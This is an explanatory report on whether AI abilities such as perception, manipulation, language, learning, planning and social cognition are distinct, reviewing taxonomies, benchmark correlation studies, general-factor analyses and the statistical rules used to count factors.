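# How AI abilities depend on one another: perception, manipulation, language, learning, planning and social cognition

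## What counts as an ability, and the six considered here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write software, label photographs, hold conversations and, less reliably, pick up objects. Researchers use the term "abilities" to describe what a system can do in general and to try to predict how it will handle new tasks. Six abilities come up often: perception, physical manipulation of objects, language, learning, planning and social cognition. A system that scores well on one kind of task usually scores well on others, but it can still be strong in language and weak in handling objects. Whether the six are separate, and how far progress in one brings progress in another, matters for forecasts of AI because abilities that improve together need a different model from abilities that improve independently.

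The field takes much of its vocabulary from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits with tests. Psychometricians have spent more than a century sorting human test results into abilities. Some of their categories fit machines badly, partly because it is hard to say what an ability is.

### Tasks and abilities

A task is a single piece of work that is scored, such as naming the animal in a photograph or stacking three blocks. A task class is a set of tasks with the same sort of demand, such as recognising objects in images. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scheme in which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel group tasks by common structure and type of objective, with board games as their example. A benchmark is a fixed, finite sample of tasks from a task class, which lets researchers test different systems on the same questions.

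Abilities are harder to define because nobody observes one directly. In *AI Evaluation*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2016) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The property is necessary for those tasks but need not be sufficient. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability and much else. From this definition he derives two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does the job it was built for, which is enough for a postcode reader. Ability-oriented evaluation measures what a system can do, or learn to do, on tasks its designers never prepared it for. *Just aware enough* (2026) adds a practical reason to evaluate abilities, which is that knowing them helps people anticipate how a system will behave outside controlled conditions or when things go wrong.

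A system's score on one task can be a poor guide to its abilities, even on closely related tasks. Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that computers reached superhuman chess in the late 1990s but took about twenty more years to reach human level at Go, using a completely different approach. He also cites a program of fewer than 1,000 lines, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that averaged about 96 across twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of around 100. Sanghi and Dowe had seen the kinds of question beforehand and programmed for them, and they said the program was not intelligent.

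Hernández-Orallo writes the score of a system on a task class as a weighted average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M

Here π is the system, M is the class of tasks, R(π, μ) is the system's result on a task μ, and p(μ) is the weight the evaluator gives that task. E is an expected value, since the same system may do better or worse on a second try. Suppose a vision system scores 0.9 on daytime photographs and 0.3 on nighttime ones. Its average is 0.6 with equal weights and 0.84 if daytime photographs get nine tenths of the weight. An evaluator who cares about the worst case will report 0.3 for the same system. Anyone who reports a level of "visual ability" has picked an M and a p, whether or not they mention it.

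Under this formula, the step from task to ability is also gradual. Merging two task classes gives a broader class and a correspondingly broader ability, and continued merging leads eventually to general intelligence. The psychologist John Carroll similarly arranged human abilities on three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes the bottom level as specialised skills or test tasks, which blurs a useful distinction between abilities and tasks. Researchers give a system test tasks and infer a narrow ability, such as spatial scanning, from the results. The six abilities belong roughly on the middle level, and performance on tasks is the evidence for them.

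### The six, with an easy and a hard case of each

Most of the examples below come from the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025. For each of nine domains, the OECD's experts describe five levels of difficulty and give typical tasks. Their ratings of AI systems are based on models such as GPT-4o, which later models have long since surpassed, but the tasks are still useful as examples.

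Perception is the ability to take in and interpret sensory information. Perception tasks range from easy ones, such as reading a barcode in a fixed setting, to hard ones, such as following moving traffic on a busy street in varying light.

Manipulation, in the robotics sense, means physically handling objects, not influencing people. Moving cereal boxes from pre-taught positions into a case is easy for a warehouse robot. Helping a person get dressed is hard because fabric bends, the person moves, and the robot must adjust without hurting anyone.

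Language is the ability to understand and produce natural language, in speech or writing. A web search that only matches keywords barely requires it. A system needs far more of this ability to hold a conversation full of shifts in tone and humour, in a language it has had to learn from a small sample.

Planning means forming a sequence of future actions to reach a goal. This definition follows *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Drawing up a timetable is easy when someone has already spelled out every constraint, but cooking a meal with whatever ingredients turn out to be available is hard because the plan has to change along the way.

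Social cognition is the ability to interpret social information and respond to it appropriately. It includes theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe, want or intend. Social tasks range from detecting that somebody is present, which is among the easiest, to judging when to interrupt a group of people, which is hard.

Learning is acquiring knowledge or skill through experience, study or instruction. An easy case is inferring an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on each attempt. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes this among its tests. A hard case is a home-care robot that keeps learning from its surroundings while it looks after an elderly person.

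Learning is also the ability that people most often confuse with the skills it produces. Programming in Python and playing the guitar are skills; abilities, in Hernández-Orallo's usage, are what allow an individual to acquire them. A model that writes good Python acquired the skill during training, so a Python exam measures what it has already learned and shows little about how well it learns now. To test learning, an examiner has to supply something the model cannot already know, such as an invented language, and compare its performance before and after studying it. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", from material they are given during a session. They also distinguish learning from memory by how each fails. A system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in a new fact and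 later loses it has a memory problem.

Developers train a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, they have a very large neural network predict each next fragment of an enormous and varied body of text, and they adjust its internal numbers (its weights) a little after each error. The network learns grammar and geography together, from the same text. In post-training, developers train the same network further on examples of good answers, on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. To add images, they convert pictures into the same kind of numerical input as text and train on the two together, either from the start or at a later stage. To add robot actions, they train on recordings of robots at work, which produces a vision-language-action model that outputs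 movements as well as words. One set of weights may therefore serve several of the six abilities, which is a large part of why people expect training on one ability to affect another.

Few tasks draw on only one ability. The OECD gives the example of a robot that must cook vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and tell the user how long it will take. This illustrates the lowest of five levels of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, because the robot has to work out little more than whether it can replace the cream. The same task would be far more demanding as a test of manipulation, where even unloading a dishwasher counts as level 4. Hernández-Orallo thinks it is very hard to build a test that isolates one ability in every kind of subject, and recommends linking each test to several abilities and each ability to several tests.

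### Three ways of dividing the same ground

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. They call the other two, problem solving and social cognition, composite because each combines several of the building blocks. They assess every faculty by what a system accomplishes, regardless of its internal mechanism.

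The OECD has nine domains. Two concern robots (manipulation, and a broader robotic intelligence) and one concerns vision. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, a domain that joins critical thinking to metacognition, and one that puts memory, learning and knowledge together. Hendrycks and colleagues start instead from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the descendant of Carroll's three levels that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They take ten components from it and combine them into a single AGI score. The six abilities land in quite different places:

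| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A faculty of its own, including the perception of text | Vision; no separate domain for hearing | Visual processing and auditory processing |
| Manipulation | Motor control, one entry under generation | Manipulation, and in part robotic intelligence | Left out on purpose |
| Language | Comprehension under perception, production under generation | A domain of its own | Reading and writing; speech under auditory processing |
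| Learning | A faculty of its own | Shares a domain with knowledge and memory | Mainly long-term memory storage |
| Planning | Part of executive functions | Part of problem solving | Part of on-the-spot reasoning |
| Social cognition | A composite faculty | Social interaction | Theory of mind, under on-the-spot reasoning |

The DeepMind scheme does not count language as a faculty, though most people would name it first. Schemes differ even more in how they treat manipulation. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), that decision removes six physical or sensory abilities from the sixteen broad ones in a standard psychometric list. The closest remaining ability to manipulation is moving a pointer on a screen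 quickly and accurately.

The six abilities also leave out memory, metacognition, general reasoning, attention, creativity and speed. Memory is a separate faculty in DeepMind's list and accounts for three of the ten psychometric components. Metacognition is a faculty for DeepMind and a domain for the OECD, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not list it. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their score, whereas Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

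Some schemes also build dependence into their definitions. The OECD's language scale includes reasoning and learning among its six dimensions, and its social scale includes aspects of language, problem solving and physical embodiment. A system that improves at reasoning may therefore score higher on the language scale without writing any better. When two such ratings rise together, some of the agreement comes from how the scales were defined. Limited testing makes this harder to sort out. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of its framework, lists the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation. They include learning, social cognition and the executive functions, which contain planning.

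No fact about the world determines the right way to divide abilities. When Hernández-Orallo and Vold built a list to cover people, animals and machines, they separated two abilities if a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other, but they also wanted a manageable number. They settled on fourteen, one of which, sensorimotor interaction, covers both recognising things and handling them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes further and combines vision, smell, touch and movement in one category, which it calls ad hoc. The sixteen scales in *Scales++* (2025) include five for different kinds of knowledge but none for planning or handling objects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the psychometric approach, though based on a well-tested theory of human abilities, still requires someone to decide how to adapt the tests to machines,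 weight the domains and add up the results. The list of six used here usefully includes physical handling, where machines and people differ so visibly, but its drawback is that it leaves out memory, on which most of the six rely.

### One model, many models, or the whole field

Categories that come from human test results carry a further risk. Hernández-Orallo warns that they may group two quite different things as one ability simply because the two go together in humans, which does not guarantee that they go together in machines. Whether something counts as a single ability may therefore depend on who or what has it.

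In the simplest case, a profile describes one model, which might score high in language and low in planning. But modern systems also include search tools, instructions and other software around the model, and Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system. They concede that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

A correlation between language and planning scores exists only across many models, and adding a batch of weak models to the sample can change it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) avoids part of this problem by rating how much of each ability every test question demands and deriving a system's level from those demands, so that the level does not depend on which other systems took the test.

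Then there is the field as a whole, meaning the best available system for each task class. Statements that "AI can now do" something are usually about the field in this sense. In 2016 Hernández-Orallo listed chess, speech recognition, television quizzes and poker among the achievements of AI, and added that no system could do, or learn to do, all of them. The OECD's ratings often describe the field too. The OECD put both ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, although ChatGPT-4o had a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO had a body and weaker social problem solving. A field can improve at language through one company's chatbot and at manipulation through another company's robot arm in the same year, without any single machine getting better at both.

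## Whether models good at one ability are good at the others

To find out whether models that are good at language are also good at planning, researchers give many models the same tests and check whether the high scorers on one test are also the high scorers on the others. The method goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. As Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on quite different cognitive tests correlated positively, and he proposed that a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained this.

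A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how models' scores on two tests are related. At 1 the scores rise together in a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 the models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. When every pair of tests in a battery correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between cognitive tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that researchers have also found a positive manifold in dogs, orangutans and deer.

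A positive manifold is a fairly weak condition, because it requires only that every pair of tests have a correlation above zero. One of Krakauer's pairs of AI benchmarks, a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, meets it with a correlation of only 0.04, so the strength of the correlations matters more than their sign.

### From a table of correlations to one factor

Suppose a group of models takes three tests, and the scores on each pair of tests correlate at 0.7. The researcher first rescales each test's scores to have a variance of 1. (Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.) The total variance of the three tests is then 3.

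Next the researcher looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, under the rule that the squared weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. The three tests are interchangeable in this example, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 7.2 / 3 = 2.4

The three ones are the variances of the tests, and the six 0.7s are the correlations between the three pairs of tests, with each pair counted twice. The first component therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 3 units of variance, or 80%. The other two components account for 0.3 each.

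If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Three unrelated tests would still give a share of one third, so the baseline for judging 80% is one third rather than zero. The share also falls as the number of tests grows. Twelve tests that all correlate at 0.7 give 72.5%, compared with 80% for three, although the models are equally consistent in both cases.

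Factor analysis, a related method, gives yet another percentage. It assumes that each score is the sum of a part due to a common factor and a part specific to that test. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, each test's correlation with the factor, called its loading, is √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor then accounts for 70% of each test's variance. A researcher who counts only the variance that the tests share would report 100% for the same data. Published studies of AI models use all three ways of counting, so a gap of ten percentage points between two studies may come from the calculation alone.

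In each case the result is a general factor, meaning one statistical dimension that summarises what all the tests in the battery share.

### What the measurements found

In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a public repository. Many were near-copies of one another, and after pruning they kept 591. They assembled twelve tests from existing benchmarks, covering mathematics, reading, common sense, and knowledge of subjects such as medicine and law. All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

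They offer two reasons why the models' figure might exceed the human one, but neither fully explains the gap. First, a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less random error, and random error lowers correlations. On only the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63, still well above the human average. Second, their tests were all verbal and so more alike than those in a full human battery. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human intelligence test, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

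In their table of correlations, the lowest figure, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, while European history and health knowledge correlate at 0.94. Tests that look similar do not always correlate more closely than tests that look different.

Two tests can correlate strongly even when models score much higher on one than on the other. In the same data, the 591 models averaged 74% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences and 18% on school arithmetic problems, yet scores on the two tests correlated at 0.69. A general factor is therefore compatible with every model being strong at one ability and weak at another, as long as the models rank in roughly the same order on both.

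Later studies used harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions, to 0.94 on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Two of the benchmarks require a model to act over many steps, either working at a computer's command line or serving a customer using software tools. Both have loadings above 0.8, so the pattern extends beyond exam questions.

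*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same company's leaderboard from July 2026. Its main sample has 96 configurations, each a model at one setting for how long it reasons. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tool use. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance.

The research organisation Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks. These use only the order of the models, not the gaps between their scores, which suits benchmarks where scores bunch up near the maximum. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a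 coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Epoch AI's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and a later paragraph swaps the 0.68 and 0.79 figures. The first version fits the page's conclusion. A larger worry is that some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. Chance affects the median over a hundred or more pairs much less than it affects any single pair's correlation.

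| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66%, general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Not reported | 75%, general factor |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 0.79, by rank | 79%, first component |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair | 15 or 17 | 0.73, by rank (median) | Not calculated |

Two more results fall in or below this range. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in a different collection of benchmark results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites an earlier study of 29 models with a mean correlation of 0.56, which is the lowest of the group but still above the human average.

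These studies are not fully independent, because two draw on the same leaderboard and several benchmarks appear in more than one battery. Still, none of them found a battery of text tests on which the models' scores were unrelated or negatively correlated.

### What pushes the correlations up

All of these figures depend heavily on which models are included. The following invented data gives the scores of five current models and three much older ones on a language test and a planning test.

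| Model | Generation | Language | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Current | 80 | 84 |
| B | Current | 82 | 86 |
| C | Current | 84 | 80 |
| D | Current | 86 | 88 |
| E | Current | 88 | 82 |
| F | Old | 30 | 32 |
| G | Old | 32 | 28 |
| H | Old | 34 | 30 |

Among the five current models, the correlation between language and planning scores is −0.10, so a buyer choosing between them would learn almost nothing about planning from the language scores. Including the three old models raises the correlation to 0.99, mostly because of the distance between two clusters of points, one near 30 and the other near 84. Using rank correlation reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, with the value rising from −0.10 to 0.67.

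Epoch AI warns that its own matrix has this problem. One of its benchmarks, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, whose order can vary more from test to test.

One remedy is to subtract the score predicted by each model's release date and correlate the remainders. In the invented data, subtracting each generation's average brings the correlation back down to −0.17. The drop is much smaller in real data. When Krakauer did this for 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and he reports that the mean correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten pairwise correlations stayed positive. The starting mean was probably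 higher than 0.82, because he gives the same figure for a different set of eight benchmarks, and a 90% component over five tests implies an average of about 0.87.

Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in his general factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. He also reports that when Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by model size on another leaderboard, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In these studies, the spread of models inflates the correlations, but much of the correlation remains after adjusting for release date or size.

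The raw and adjusted figures are both valid, but they have different uses. Newer models are better at most of these tests, and the adjustment removes that progress along with everything else that changed over time. The raw figure is therefore the right one for checking whether language and planning scores have risen over the same years, while the adjusted figure is more useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

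A second concern is that many models are related. Developers often build new models by adjusting or merging existing ones, so 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 unrelated people would. Duplication seems to have little effect on the averages, though. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models and got very similar results. When Zhu reduced his data to one entry per model, the general factor's share rose to about 90%. Even without duplicates, the models are not independent, because most of them learned from overlapping collections of internet text. This makes the results less certain than the sample sizes suggest and may also raise the correlations.

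Developers also know which benchmarks the public will look at, and Krakauer points out that they optimise for those benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that human testing lacks. If some companies prepare their models for all ten tests on a well-known leaderboard and others prepare for none, the prepared models will tend to score higher on all ten, so the scores would correlate even if each test required a completely separate skill. Ilić and Gignac similarly leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise that the models picked up in training. Adjusting for release date cannot settle this, because companies that release models in the same month may have prepared to very different degrees.

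### What the batteries leave out

Ilić and Gignac used twelve tests, all of them text. They list the lack of visual, memory and speed tests as a limitation, and for this reason decline to call their factor artificial general intelligence. The ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed are also text. Zhu's source included one benchmark with images, but he left it out because too few models had been tested on it. Including it would have reduced his sample from 96 models to at most 66. None of the three studies included a robot task.

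This leaves most of the question about the six abilities open. Six abilities make fifteen pairs, nine of which involve perception or manipulation. The other six pairs combine language, planning, learning and social cognition, but the three batteries have no dedicated test of learning or social cognition. They provide much evidence only on the pair of language and planning, and the evidence on planning is indirect because it comes from tasks such as programming and customer service, which require a plan among many other things.

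Manipulation is hard to add because a correlation requires the same models to take both tests, and a chatbot with no arm cannot attempt to fold a towel. Giving every chatbot a zero would not help, because a correlation cannot be calculated when all models get the same score on a test. A useful set of tests would need a sizeable group of systems that can all read, see and move things, and that vary enough for their scores to differ. The systems would also have to use the same robot hardware, because otherwise a model could score higher just by having a better gripper.

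Limited evidence suggests that the text results may not extend to perception. Besides their factor analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, mostly from 2025, text and image versions of three psychological tests. The models did worse with images on all three. In one test, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. On the hard version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when a text description came with the picture. People's scores on this test did not differ significantly between text and images.

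Scores on their visual puzzles, in which a model completes a grid of shapes, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are far too few to establish that visual reasoning is separate from other abilities, and newer models may behave differently. But text-only tests could not have revealed this weak correlation, however many models were tested.

### A summary of scores, not yet a cause

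A general factor is useful for prediction. Zhu predicted scores on each of his four work-related benchmarks from the average of the other eleven benchmarks, and the prediction captured about 77% of the variation between configurations. A model's results on most of a leaderboard are therefore enough to make a decent guess at a missing score.

A single correlation is a weaker guide. If two tests correlate at 0.7, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on the first should score about 0.7 standard deviations above average on the second. The typical error of that prediction is still 71% as large as it would be without the first score.

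The general factor need not correspond to anything inside the models. By a mathematical theorem, the first principal component has a positive weight on every test whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, whatever produced the scores. Finding a general factor therefore adds no evidence for a common cause beyond the positive correlations themselves. The analysis does measure how well one number can summarize the scores on all the tests.

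Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is the statistical pattern of correlated scores across tests. Psychological *g* is a real capacity that causes the pattern, such as the "mental energy" that Spearman had in mind. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether psychological *g* exists in people, and several theories accept psychometric *g* but reject the underlying capacity. With AI models, the same table of scores could result from a shared capacity or from a development budget that pays for better training in every subject at once.

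They make different predictions about what happens when a model is changed. If a developer trains one model on the first of the three tests that all correlate at 0.7 until its score rises by one standard deviation, and its other two scores stay the same, its score on the first component rises by 0.37 standard deviations because the first test is part of the sum. That rise would suggest that the model had gained general ability, even though it had improved on only one test.

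## Whether the abilities can be told apart

A general factor does not rule out separate abilities. Models that do well on vision tests may also do well on language tests, while scores on the vision tests still correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the language tests. In that case, it would be reasonable to call vision a separate ability.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

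The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into two criteria in 1959. Different tests of one ability must correlate strongly with each other (the convergent criterion), and more strongly than they correlate with tests of other abilities (the discriminant criterion). To apply these criteria to vision and language, a researcher compares the average correlation among the vision tests, among the language tests, and between the vision tests and the language tests.

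Distinct abilities can be correlated. Vision and language, for example, could correlate at 0.7 and still meet the discriminant criterion, as long as the correlations within each ability are reliably higher.

Tests can also meet one criterion and fail the other. If two vision tests correlate at only 0.1, they probably don't measure a single ability, even if they correlate only weakly with language tests. If they correlate at 0.8 with each other but also at 0.8 with every language test, they give no reason to credit models with a separate visual ability. The gap between the vision tests' correlation with each other and their correlations with language tests also has to exceed sampling error. With 96 models, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of 0.05 would be weak evidence that the abilities are separate.

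Campbell and Fiske also wanted researchers to measure each ability by more than one method, because a shared format can make test scores correlate. Models that often mishandle multiple-choice questions will lose marks on both a biology test and a law test in that format, so the two scores will correlate more than the subjects alone would explain.

### Two groups that a common rule can miss

Researchers rarely compare the averages directly. They usually run a factor analysis and count the factors, which can give a different answer.

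Suppose a large group of models takes two vision tests and two language tests. The two vision tests correlate at 0.8, as do the two language tests, and each vision test correlates with each language test at c. The first principal component is the equally weighted sum of all four tests, with variance 1 + 0.8 + 2c. The second is the vision scores minus the language scores, with variance 1 + 0.8 − 2c. The other two components, which separate the tests within each pair, each have variance 0.2.

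| Correlation between vision and language tests | First component | Second component | Factors kept if variance must exceed 1 | Factors kept to reach 85% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |

Kaiser's rule, one of the most common ways to decide how many factors to keep, is to keep only components whose variance exceeds 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single test does. When c is 0.7, a researcher who follows the rule will report one factor, although the models have two groups of abilities by Campbell and Fiske's criteria. With these four tests, the researcher will detect the second group only if c is below 0.4.

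Correlations between AI benchmarks are rarely that low. Epoch AI's median correlations are 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, close to the first row of the table. Finding one factor in such data is therefore weak evidence that the categories measure the same ability.

The number of tests also matters. If k vision tests and k language tests correlate at 0.8 within each group and 0.7 between groups, the second component has a variance of 0.2 + 0.1k, which is 1 with eight tests per group and 1.1 with nine. A researcher with two tests of each kind would therefore report one factor, while a researcher studying the same models with nine of each would report two.

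### Why studies find one, three or eight factors

Published counts of factors differ about as much as we would expect from this arithmetic. In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models released between 2020 and early 2023, using 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by the Hull method, which finds the point after which adding factors no longer improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

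The three factors together explained 82% of the variance in scores. Correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so they were related but far from identical. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with 29 models. RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.26, and researchers usually want it below about 0.08. A separate Bayesian analysis, which estimated the number of factors from the data, also found three and grouped the tasks in much the same way.

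The "language modelling" tests here mostly measure how accurately a model predicts the next fragment of ordinary text. Models with instruction tuning (post-training on examples of following instructions) tended to do worse on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and better on reasoning (0.44). A single general factor cannot represent that pattern. But only eight of the models had instruction tuning, and three small ones from OpenAI's InstructGPT series had the lowest language-modelling scores in the sample. The two largest InstructGPT models scored above average on both factors, so the apparent trade-off may apply mainly to small models.

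All of these models are long obsolete. The choice of tests limits which abilities a factor analysis can find. Zhu's 2026 leaderboard data contains no tests of raw text prediction, so a language-modelling factor could not appear in it even if current models had one.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The factors are labelled general language understanding, fine-grained inference between sentences, reading long documents, following instructions in open-ended writing, specialist question answering, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. The researchers had two language models propose these labels from summaries of the tasks most closely associated with each factor.

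Surprisingly, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another belong to different factors, while mathematics shares a factor with judging whether summaries are faithful. Maimon and colleagues suggest that exactness matters in both mathematics and judging summaries. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the analysis, and one could probably find something in common between many other pairs of tests.

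Apart from language, only one of the eight, social and ethical judgement, corresponds to any of this report's six abilities. Its highest loading is 0.38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, so it accounts for only 14% of the differences between models on that test. This hardly counts as evidence for a separate social ability.

Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor with a variance above 1, and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. With 44 tests, a factor passes Kaiser's rule if it accounts for just 2.3% of the total variance, compared with 8.3% for 12 tests. Even if 60 models had purely random scores on 44 tests, more than a dozen components would pass the rule.

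They also assumed that the factors are uncorrelated. Zhu explains that when tests share a strong general factor, this assumption makes the method spread the shared variance over several supposedly independent dimensions. A dominant general factor is then hard to find even if one exists.

The eight factors are still more than noise. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared with little change, and removing any one task had little effect. When they allowed only six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared. These checks show that the pattern is stable within this collection of models and tests, but another collection might not produce the same eight. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

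In Zhu's data, the number of factors ranges from one to four depending on the rule used to count them. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if its variance exceeds the value that the same component would reach 5% of the time in random data of the same size. In his 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, the first component had a variance of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79, and the second had 0.91 against 1.57, so parallel analysis gives one factor. Kaiser's rule also gives one. The first two components together cover 87% of the variance, so an 85% requirement would give two. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards better fit and penalises extra parameters, gives four.

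The same table of scores thus supports one, two or four factors, depending on the rule used to choose the number. Parallel analysis guards well against mistaking noise for an ability, but it can miss a small real group. The information criterion detects smaller patterns, including some too minor to name. A report that models have "one ability" or "eight abilities" means little unless it also gives the rule.

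### Structures chosen in advance

Another approach is to write down several possible structures first and see which one best matches the data. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures this way in *AI Cartography*. They used data from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, consisting of each model's answers to individual questions from six text benchmarks.

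| Structure | Assumption | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every benchmark | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | One ability per benchmark, all driven by a general ability | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
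| Bifactor | A general ability plus an independent remainder for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, with remainders free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Lower misfit is better. AUC measures how well the method predicts which of the answers the researchers held back are correct. It is the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a correct answer than to a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

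Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which does well on both measures. The correlated bifactor has the lowest misfit but predicts much worse, which typically means that a flexible model has fitted noise in the data. The bifactor result supports a version of "internally correlated, externally distinct", since the questions within each benchmark still have something in common after the general factor is accounted for. What they share is modest, however, as one general factor alone reaches an AUC of 0.90.

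The structure has seven factors because the leaderboard has six benchmarks. Adding another benchmark would add another factor, so the seven factors are not evidence that there are seven abilities.

In a further check, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions at random among the benchmarks, keeping each benchmark the same size, and refitted the structures. The flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit doesn't establish that the questions belong together under the benchmark names their designers chose. The researchers also found pairs of questions that stayed related under every structure they tried, which suggests that some agreement comes from shared quirks of the evaluation.

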